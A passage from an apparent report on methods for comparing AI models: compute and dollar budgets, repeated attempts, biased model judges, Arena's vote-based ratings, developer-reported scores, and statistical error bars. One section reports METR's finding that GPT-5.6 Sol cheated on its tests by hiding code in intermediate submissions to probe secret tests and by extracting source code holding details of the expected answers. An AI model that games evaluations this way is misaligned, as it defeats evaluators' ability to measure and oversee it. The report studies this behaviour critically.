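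The conversion to 5 million is also about right, at least for the one session that Dubach measured. Leaving out cached tokens reduces that session's token count by a factor of 18, which would turn 100 million into about 5.6 million. The converted figure is only comparable with evaluations that ignore cached tokens. The limits of 5 to 30 million in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment include them, so 100 million is generous compared with those limits.

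A shared token limit distorts the gap between models only if one would gain more than the others from extra tokens, so the limit was not necessarily unfair to Kimi K3. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, so 100 million tokens can be enough. The critics could still be right about the other nine, because the institutes did not report how many of those attempts reached the limit or whether the model was still making progress at that point.

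### Three hundred dollars per problem

Epoch AI limited each attempt to $300 or 72 hours on FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

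With a $200 limit and the same work up to that point, GPT-6 Astra would also have scored zero, leaving no gap. A higher limit might have widened the gap, since all 66 of Astra's failed attempts ran to the limit.

The test also shows that a budget in money depends on correct prices. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI's software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half the true rates. The failed attempts had in fact cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and struck out a third solution that had cost $405. They could not correct for any effect that seeing the wrong remaining budget had on the model's behaviour. When the model had actually spent $300, the tool that tracked its budget showed about $140 left.

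Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Including the benchmark run, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. The cost per solved conjecture was about $10,000 in the benchmark run and $44,000 overall, though some of the extra money was spent solving the same conjectures again.

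These five solutions shouldn't be compared with the other models' zeros, because Epoch AI gave only GPT-6 Astra the extra attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the conjectures as solved by late October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The solutions from elsewhere can't go on the same curve without the cost of each proof and of the failed attempts.

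### Repeated attempts

Money can pay for one long attempt or for several shorter ones. If a model solves a given task with probability p in one attempt, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 76% chance of solving it within four attempts. The gain from extra attempts depends on how a model's successes are spread over the tasks. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50% with a single attempt, but with four attempts the first stays at 50% and the second reaches 94%.

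Real models fall between these extremes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, the total would have been about eleven. The attempts on Erdős's conjectures were similarly mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, at costs between $47 and $271, and two others in one attempt out of three each.

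Best-of-n selection means making n attempts and keeping the best one, which requires a way to identify it. Lean can check a proof automatically, and an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but for a medical question the model or its user has to choose. If they pick a correct answer with probability s when at least one attempt is correct, the success rate is s times the formula above. Picking at random brings it back to p. An evaluator who uses the answer key to select the best attempt therefore reports a result that many users couldn't get.

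McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, sometimes telling them whether an answer was correct and sometimes only that it was saved. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark. Being told whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but a real user asking a new question like those in Humanity's Last Exam wouldn't have that information.

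They also compared one long attempt with several short ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-answering tests such as HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and worst on tasks where the model builds up work in a persistent environment. A fair comparison at equal cost must include the cost of every attempt, so five attempts at $20 each belong at $100 on the curve.

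The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on cyber tests, proposes judging whether a cyber task is economically feasible by its cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Evaluators can also use this figure to compare models. A model that succeeds 10% of the time at $1 per attempt costs $10 per success, and one that succeeds 60% of the time at $10 per attempt costs about $17. The weaker model is the better buy if failures do no harm and checking is cheap. As the spending limit per attempt rises, cost per success usually falls, then climbs again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a buyer, but the model may be able to do much more with a higher one.

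### How quickly equal-money comparisons date

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, then fitted a trend to the models that were the best value at the time. At that rate, $1 buys after six months what $2.20 to $3.20 buys today. If the prices of A and B in the invented example both fell this fast, A's 12-point lead at $1 would shrink to between 5 and 7 points in six months, and B would lead after a year at the faster rate.

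Existing models don't get cheaper nearly that fast, however. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares two price indexes for AI services from January 2025 to July 2026. An index that follows the same models over time fell by about 7% a year, while one that adjusts for capability fell by about 40% a year per token, because developers release better models at prices close to those of the models they surpass. The size of the second fall depends heavily on the scale used to measure capability, and price per token doesn't measure the price of a finished task. Even so, the finding explains why these comparisons go out of date. The result for A and B may stay roughly true, but within months a buyer with $1 will be choosing between other models.

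Cost comparisons between American and Chinese models have already reversed in this way. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. By May 2026, CAISI had found a newer DeepSeek model cheaper than its closest American counterpart on most benchmarks.

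By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A fixed dollar limit that is ample for this year's best models may therefore stop next year's before they finish a task. Results from comparisons at equal spending need to be reported with the date and the prices used.

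### Reporting the budget

Publishing the curve takes little more work than publishing a score. The evaluator runs every model once at a high limit and records how much each run had spent when it succeeded. Counting the runs that succeeded within a smaller budget then gives the score at that budget. This is only approximate if the model is told its budget, since it may work differently with $300 than with $20. A few runs at a low limit will show how large the difference is.

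Evaluators should report the limit's unit, the kinds of token that count, any weights, and the number of attempts. They should also report the share of runs that hit the limit, because it shows how far a score might rise with a larger budget. If a model solves 40% of the tasks and another 2% of its runs end at the limit, more money could raise its score to 42% at most. If 35% of its runs end there, it could reach 75%. A rival at 50% is clearly ahead in the first case but not in the second. For GPT-6 Astra on Erdős's conjectures, the possible scores range from 3% to 100%, so the reported score measures only what the model can do for $300.

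## Graders and evaluators

After a model finishes a task, a grader decides whether its answer is correct. Most benchmarks use a program, a second model or human voters as the grader, and all three make mistakes. These mistakes distort a comparison between two models most when the grader makes them more often for one model than for the other.

Suppose a model gets a share p of the tasks right, and the grader rejects a share m of the correct answers and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The model then scores

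score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a grader rejects a fraction m of a model's correct answers and accepts a fraction f of its wrong ones. If m and f are the same for two models, the measured gap is (1 − m − f) times the true gap, so when m and f are both 5%, a ten-point gap shrinks to nine. If m or f differs between the models, the grader can create a gap between equally accurate models. For example, if two models are each right 60% of the time, and the grader accepts all their correct answers, 5% of the first model's wrong answers and 15% of the second's, the first model scores 62% and the second 66%.

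### Automatic tests and answer matching

For questions with short answers, a program compares the model's final answer with a key. The program may treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, or fail to find the answer in a long response, as may have happened to GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's prompt. On multiple-choice questions, a model can pick the right answer through wrong reasoning or by guessing. If models guess among four options when they can't solve a question, they are right a quarter of the time, so a ten-point difference in the share of questions two models can solve becomes a 7.5-point difference in their scores.

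For software tasks, the grader runs the model's code against tests, which can be too strict or too lenient, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. Rules for grading an agent's individual steps can be both at once. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by public votes, also scores how reliably agents use the command line. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that its rules for detecting failed commands flagged some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed errors inside chains of commands. On 12 October 2026 Arena replaced the rules with a model judge. It also changed the scoring formula, which had measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failure and so gave no credit to an agent that never failed. Many models' scores shifted, but because Arena made both changes together, the new ranking can't be used to tell how much the old rules had distorted the scores.

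### Models as judges

Essays, medical advice and office work have no answer key, so evaluators often use a model to choose the better of two answers or to check one answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Developers build both the judging models and the models being judged, so a judge may be biased toward models from its own family.

A judge from a strong model family should prefer its own family's answers to those of others, because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that testing for this preference can therefore find a bias where none exists. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing each judge's scores with reference judgments of the same answers.

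Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a solution that needs no reference judgments. They had four families of open-weight models judge each other's answers to 194 prompts, in every combination and in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own answers. The average support that judge family j gives to answers from family c is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

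where b(c) is the general quality of family c's answers and γ(j, c) is any extra support from that particular judge. With four families, comparing a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the others gives 4/3 × [b(f) + γ(f, f)], which mixes quality with bias. Comparing the four judges' support for the same family gives 4/3 × γ(f, f), and quality drops out.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Apparent bias, obvious check | Bias with quality held equal |
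|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

Yi's judge gave Yi's answers about half its support, compared with 42.1% from the other three judges, so it favoured Yi even though a roughly even split looks neutral. The average bias was 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking that uses a model judge.

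These judges were also unstable. Their verdicts changed in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Random choices would produce 50%, so the judges must have favored one position, and they chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Averaging the two orders cancels this bias, but it also turns every reversed verdict into a tie and discards any real preference the judge had.

All four families date from 2024, but newer judges have biases too. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on criteria that a program can verify. They measured how often each judge passed answers that had failed (f in the formula above), then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio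 was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

The figure for GPT-5 is less serious than it looks, because 97% of its verdicts were correct. If it marked as correct 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own, and its code failed a fifth of the tests, the bias would add about two percentage points to its score. The bias may not be favouritism, since a model that missed a bug when writing code could easily miss it again when checking the code, but the effect on the measured capability gap is the same either way.

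The distortion was larger on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five judges did, and the bias changed some models' scores by up to 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, was stricter with its own answers than with others'. Using a panel reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In a separate test on instruction-following, more reasoning effort made no difference to the bias.

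Model judges can be biased by labels naming the author as well as by the text itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the sets were unlabeled, but judges raised the scores of sets labeled as their own and lowered the scores of sets labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen them.

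Evaluators should therefore hide the names, but judges can still see the style of ordinary text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges were much better at predicting the wording of their own family's answers, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family bias by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the bias, but their result fits well with what Chae and colleagues found when they removed the text.

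Graders can also favor style over accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction-following. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities noticeably improved model judges' ratings but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers.

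### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, collects votes from the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would reward models that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(A) − β(B))))

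A model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's should win 73% of the votes between them. Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them into chess-style ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Two models can be compared even if they have never faced each other, as long as a chain of opponents connects them.

Voters like long, well-formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang corrected for this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by adding a term γ · z to the difference between the two models' strengths. Here z measures how the answers differ in style, meaning their length and their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists, and γ is the weight voters give those differences. The paper divides the difference in length by the combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against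 20 counts as 0.33. Length mattered most. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

A ranking corrected for answer length isn't necessarily the true one. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction removes the effect of real quality along with that of padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomized trials to separate the two effects.

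LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added corrections for emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ongoing chat. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the earlier replies, so it added corrections for both. Human voters can therefore show a kind of family preference too, perhaps because an answer from the same organization reads like a continuation of the conversation.

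### Private testing

In April 2025, an "experimental chat version" of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena. The Decoder reported that it fell to fifth place with the style correction switched on. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model, optimized for human preference. The version that Meta released for download ranked 32nd, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

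Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 launch. Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and did not require them to publish every score. A developer could therefore test many variants and release the one with the best rating. This raises the developer's expected rating because the best score is partly luck and the chosen variant may suit Arena's voters particularly well.

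Singh and colleagues ran two small experiments. They submitted the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

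Arena's operators disputed much of this in a published reply. They said that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, that the ratings of the identical models had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

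Arena is largely right about luck. Each identical model's rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 equally good variants would then be rated roughly 20 points too high, and further votes on the released model would correct that. But new votes do not remove the advantage of choosing the variant that voters like best. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Willison was disappointed that Arena's response avoided the issue of unpublished scores, and argued that the practice encourages developers to game the ranking. The Llama 4 episode supports him, since the version that did well with voters wasn't the one Meta released for download.

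The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, and that training on it could raise a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of its leaderboard activity, not 8.8%. This dispute is mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

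Both sides have a stake here. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena, and they disclose this. Arena has become a company and says its annualized revenue run rate reached $100 million within eight months. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants and see the results privately. Arena now treats a rating based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses luck, but not the selection of variants that suit voters' taste.

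### When the scoring rule outweighs the model

An agent can attack its own grader. METR tests models to measure their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that they complete half the time. In its June 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same kind of harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing details of the expected answer.

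| How METR counts the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, although both are based on the same tasks and runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would be more than twenty times the estimate for Opus 4.6.

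None of the three rules measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task properly but found a shortcut first, much as counting refusals as failures does. Counting it as success measures skill at breaking tests, which may interest a security team but is weak evidence of software engineering ability. Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Repairing the environments and rerunning the tasks would be better, though expensive.

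METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmarks OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. It also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced different figures.

Even without cheating, the choice of whether to give partial credit can change the measured gap. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3, the model reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, a gap of 36 percentage points as a share of the steps. Counting only complete attacks, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models in earlier tests succeeded six and seven times, a gap of 50 to 60 points. Partial credit helps measure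 how quickly a follower is improving, but a defender who wants to know whether an attack would succeed needs the number of complete attacks.

### Developers' own scores and independent ones

Developers run their own tests before a launch, and they can choose the harness, the settings and the grader. *Close, But How Close?*, a project from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared developers' published scores with independent ones for 194 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55), and this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers (p = 0.29). The project also estimated the American lead at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric.

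The project's page, dated March 2026, gives these results without naming its three data sources or specifying whether each pair of scores used the same harness, budget and tools. The 5 points may therefore come from different test conditions as much as from generous grading. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's own settings, for example, the scores it checked matched Z.ai's.

The average also can't be used to correct any single score. If the 194 pairs are independent, the width of the interval implies that the differences have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Many developers' scores must therefore be close to the independent ones or below them, and others far above. The same spread weakens the finding about countries. Even if half the pairs were Chinese and half American, a difference in bias of less than three points would usually go undetected, and three points is large compared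 with a lead that may be as small as 1.4%.

Still, the result is a good reason not to mix scores from different sources. If both developers report scores 5 points too high, the errors cancel. If an evaluator uses the developer's score for one model and an independent score for the other, the first model gains about 5 points, which could hide most of the American lead or double it. If one model has no independent score, the evaluator should run the test or leave the comparison out.

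### Evaluators with a stake

Independent evaluators depend on developers for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential information and didn't lead METR to change any conclusions. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

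Government evaluators have a different conflict of interest. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments whose companies it compares, and critics have disputed its eight-month estimate for V4 Pro. The conflict could bias its estimates in either direction, because a wide lead suggests that American policy is working, while a narrow one is an argument for spending more. An agency can affect the result without falsifying anything, through the choices of tasks, settings and models described so far. But these concerns alone don't justify dismissing CAISI's figures, since it also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

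Published methods let readers examine those choices. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so anyone can recalculate some ratings, but not the private scores at issue in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The cyber assessment of Kimi K3 lists its benchmarks and says that the American models ran with their outer safeguards off. It also says that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, because the way the model was hosted limited what the institutes could run. The other models' ratings draw on more tasks in more areas of cyber work.

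That assessment was a joint test by the British and American institutes. A second institute makes it harder for one government to shape the conclusion, and it can catch mistakes in the setup. But the institutes published a single set of results, so readers can't see whether each would have reached the same scores alone. If each institute ran the tests separately and they compared scores before agreeing on a figure, the comparison would show how much the setup affects the scores. The two governments are also close allies, so including an institute from a country without a leading developer would do more to reassure outsiders.

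Independent replication is the strongest check, but it is often possible for only one side of a gap. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is public, and anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 on it. Outsiders cannot reproduce the American models' scores, because the developers do not offer the public a version without safeguards. An institute in a third country could check both sides if the developers gave it access to versions without safeguards.

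## Combining results on one scale, with error bars

A model would score a little differently on other tasks of the same kind, and often on the same tasks a second time, so some of the gaps between models' benchmark scores are due to chance. To combine many benchmarks into one number, an evaluator first needs to know how uncertain each score is.

### How much a score varies by chance

If a model passes a share s of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

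SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors to either side. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval from 71% to 79%.

The standard error of a gap between two independent scores is √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²). Claude Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified by 11.8 points with a standard error of 2.5, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. On the olympiad questions of FrontierScience, it led by 5.0 points with a standard error of 4.2. Two equally good models would differ by 5.0 points or more about a quarter of the time.

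Comparing two models on nine benchmarks, as CAISI did, raises the risk of a false alarm. If the models were equal, the chance that at least one of nine independent comparisons would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

The formula treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this idea to separate two sources of chance. If a model attempts each of n questions K times, then

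variance of the score = [V(questions) + V(answers)/K] / n

V(questions) measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and V(answers) measures how much its answers to the same question vary. Repeating each question reduces only the contribution from V(answers). In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four attempts per question halve the variance compared with one, and even unlimited attempts would cut it by only two-thirds.

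Setting the temperature to 0, as Thakur and colleagues did in their study of wording, removes the randomness in the answers but not necessarily in the score. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread, the model would always give its likelier answer, so it would be certain to get each question either right or wrong. Miller shows that this triples V(questions). The total variance is the same as with one random attempt, but repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

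### Clustered tasks

Tasks that share a text, scenario or piece of software tend to be passed or failed together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages.

This problem probably affects the error bars on ExploitBench. CAISI scores each of the benchmark's 41 tasks on 16 "capability flags", which range from crashing the program to taking control of it, and reports standard errors between 0.9 and 1.1 points for four models. All four match the simple formula's result for 1,968 independent flags (41 × 16 × 3), so CAISI seems to have pooled three runs and treated every flag as a separate observation.

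The flags are not independent, because a model that can't crash the program is unlikely to hijack it. If a model always captured either all of a task's flags or none, there would be only 41 independent observations, and GLM-5.2's standard error would be 6.4 points instead of 0.9. The true standard error lies in between. AA-Briefcase may have the same weakness, because its 91 tasks share four scenarios.

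Even a correct error bar of this kind accounts only for variation in the tasks and answers. Changing the harness adds variation that using more tasks can't remove, as the reliability formula in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* showed.

### Paired comparisons

When two models take the same test, the same questions are usually hard for both. An evaluator can therefore compare them using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

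Suppose model A solves 140 of 200 tasks and model B solves 126, a gap of seven points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the gap has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it could easily be chance. But both models attempted the same tasks, and A solved 20 that B failed, while B solved 6 that A failed. Comparing the models task by task lowers the standard error to 2.5 points. If the models were equal, each of those 26 tasks would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur less than 1% of the time.

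Miller calls comparing two models task by task a "free" gain in precision, because it needs no extra runs. It requires results for each task, but most leaderboards and government reports publish only totals. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 9.1 points on the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, with an unpaired standard error of 4.2. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error would be about 3.0, and the evidence for a real gap would be strong instead of borderline.

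Evaluators can also use the formulas before a test to find the smallest gap it could detect. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap four times out of five takes about 970 independent questions, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers. With one random attempt per question, the same formula gives about 3,900. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so under these assumptions a single run of each model would reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more. That is enough to separate GPT-6 Astra from most open-weight models, but not to rank the leaders.

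### Ten attempts at a network attack

The July 2026 cyber test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI is small enough to check by hand. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. The two most reliable closed models in earlier testing had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10.

Fisher's exact test suits such small numbers. Kimi K3 and the weaker of the two closed models succeeded 7 times in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally good, those 7 successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts, and the chance that Kimi K3 got at most one of them would be

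[C(10,0) · C(10,7) + C(10,1) · C(10,6)] / C(20,7) = (120 + 2,100) / 77,520 = 2.9%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Counting splits that are equally lopsided in the other direction doubles this to about 0.06. For the model with 7 successes, the same calculation gives 0.02. By the usual 5% threshold, one gap is significant and the other is not, although they differ by a single success.

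Kimi K3 is very probably less reliable than the closed models, but the gap could be narrow or huge. Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and the closed models in a combined 13 of 20, a difference with a p-value of about 0.007. The 95% interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, and for the model with 6 successes it runs from 26% to 88%. The comparison also makes the closed models look slightly better than they are, because they were the best of several. Reliably telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one would take about 40 attempts per model.

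The average step reached (17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the most capable American models) is stronger evidence, because each attempt yields a number from 0 to 32 instead of a yes or no. The institutes did not publish the individual attempts. If attempts typically vary by about eight steps and each average covers ten of them, the gap of 11.5 steps has a standard error of 3.6 and is therefore more than three standard errors from zero. Even if the attempts were as scattered as the published figures allow, the gap would be about two standard errors. Kimi K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, is less than two standard errors if attempts vary by about eight steps.

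The ExploitBench results in the same assessment also suggest a large gap. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in 41 samples, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average. Chance alone would almost never produce that difference. Kimi K3 may still be capable of arbitrary code execution, however, since a model with a 7% success rate would fail all 41 times in about one test out of twenty.

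Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on these 41 tasks alone, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models' ratings. The interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but it can't account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is much better or worse at other cyber work than at writing exploits.

### Weighted averages

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is a weighted average, which is how Artificial Analysis builds its index. If model M scores s(M, k) on benchmark k, and the weights w(k) add up to 1, then

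index(M) = Σ w(k) · s(M, k)

Averaging reduces noise. If an index averages nine equally weighted benchmarks, each with a standard error of 4 points, the index has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the gap between two models has a standard error of 1.9. A lead of one or two points on such an index is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

Anyone can recalculate a weighted average, but it has three drawbacks. Every model has to take every test. The weights are a matter of judgement. And a point counts the same anywhere on the scale, although near the top it represents a larger difference in odds.

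The published weights also differ from each benchmark's actual influence on the ranking. Suppose two benchmarks count equally, and models score between 20% and 70% on one and between 88% and 93% on the other. The ranking will depend almost entirely on the benchmark with the wider spread. scaling01 objects to the Artificial Analysis index partly because it ignores how difficult each benchmark is and how well each one separates models.

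### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ passes a task of difficulty δ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A model with ability θ has odds exp(θ − δ) of succeeding on a task with difficulty δ, so its chance is even when ability equals difficulty. When models A and B attempt the same task, δ cancels, and the ratio of their odds is exp(θ(A) − θ(B)) on every task. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded passes and failures.

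This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose the tasks within each test are equally hard, Alder and Birch score 73% and 50% on test X, and Birch and Cedar score 27% and 50% on test Y. Odds of 73 to 27 correspond to a difference of 1 between ability and difficulty, and even odds to a difference of 0, so Alder and Cedar are each 1 unit above Birch. Alder and Cedar are therefore equally able, even though Alder scored 73% on its test and Cedar scored 50% on its own.

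CAISI uses this one-parameter version and rescales the abilities so that 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds. In its May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The ratio of their odds is

10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance, and where V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 would have a 61% chance. Each score has a 95% interval of ±28 points, so if the errors are independent, the interval for the gap is ±40 points, and GPT-5.5's odds of success are between 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's.

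Gaps on whole benchmarks are usually much smaller than a 14-fold odds ratio suggests, probably because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. On PortBench, for example, the two models scored 78% and 44%, an odds ratio of only 4.5. Suppose V4 Pro has a 95% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 5% chance on each of the rest, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 99.6% chance on the easy half and 43% on the hard half, for an average of 71%. The 93% figure therefore applies only to single tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

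IRT doesn't remove the need to choose weights. When fitting its model, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine that CAISI ran on V4 Pro, so it counted roughly as much as the three mathematics tests combined.

### Epoch AI's index

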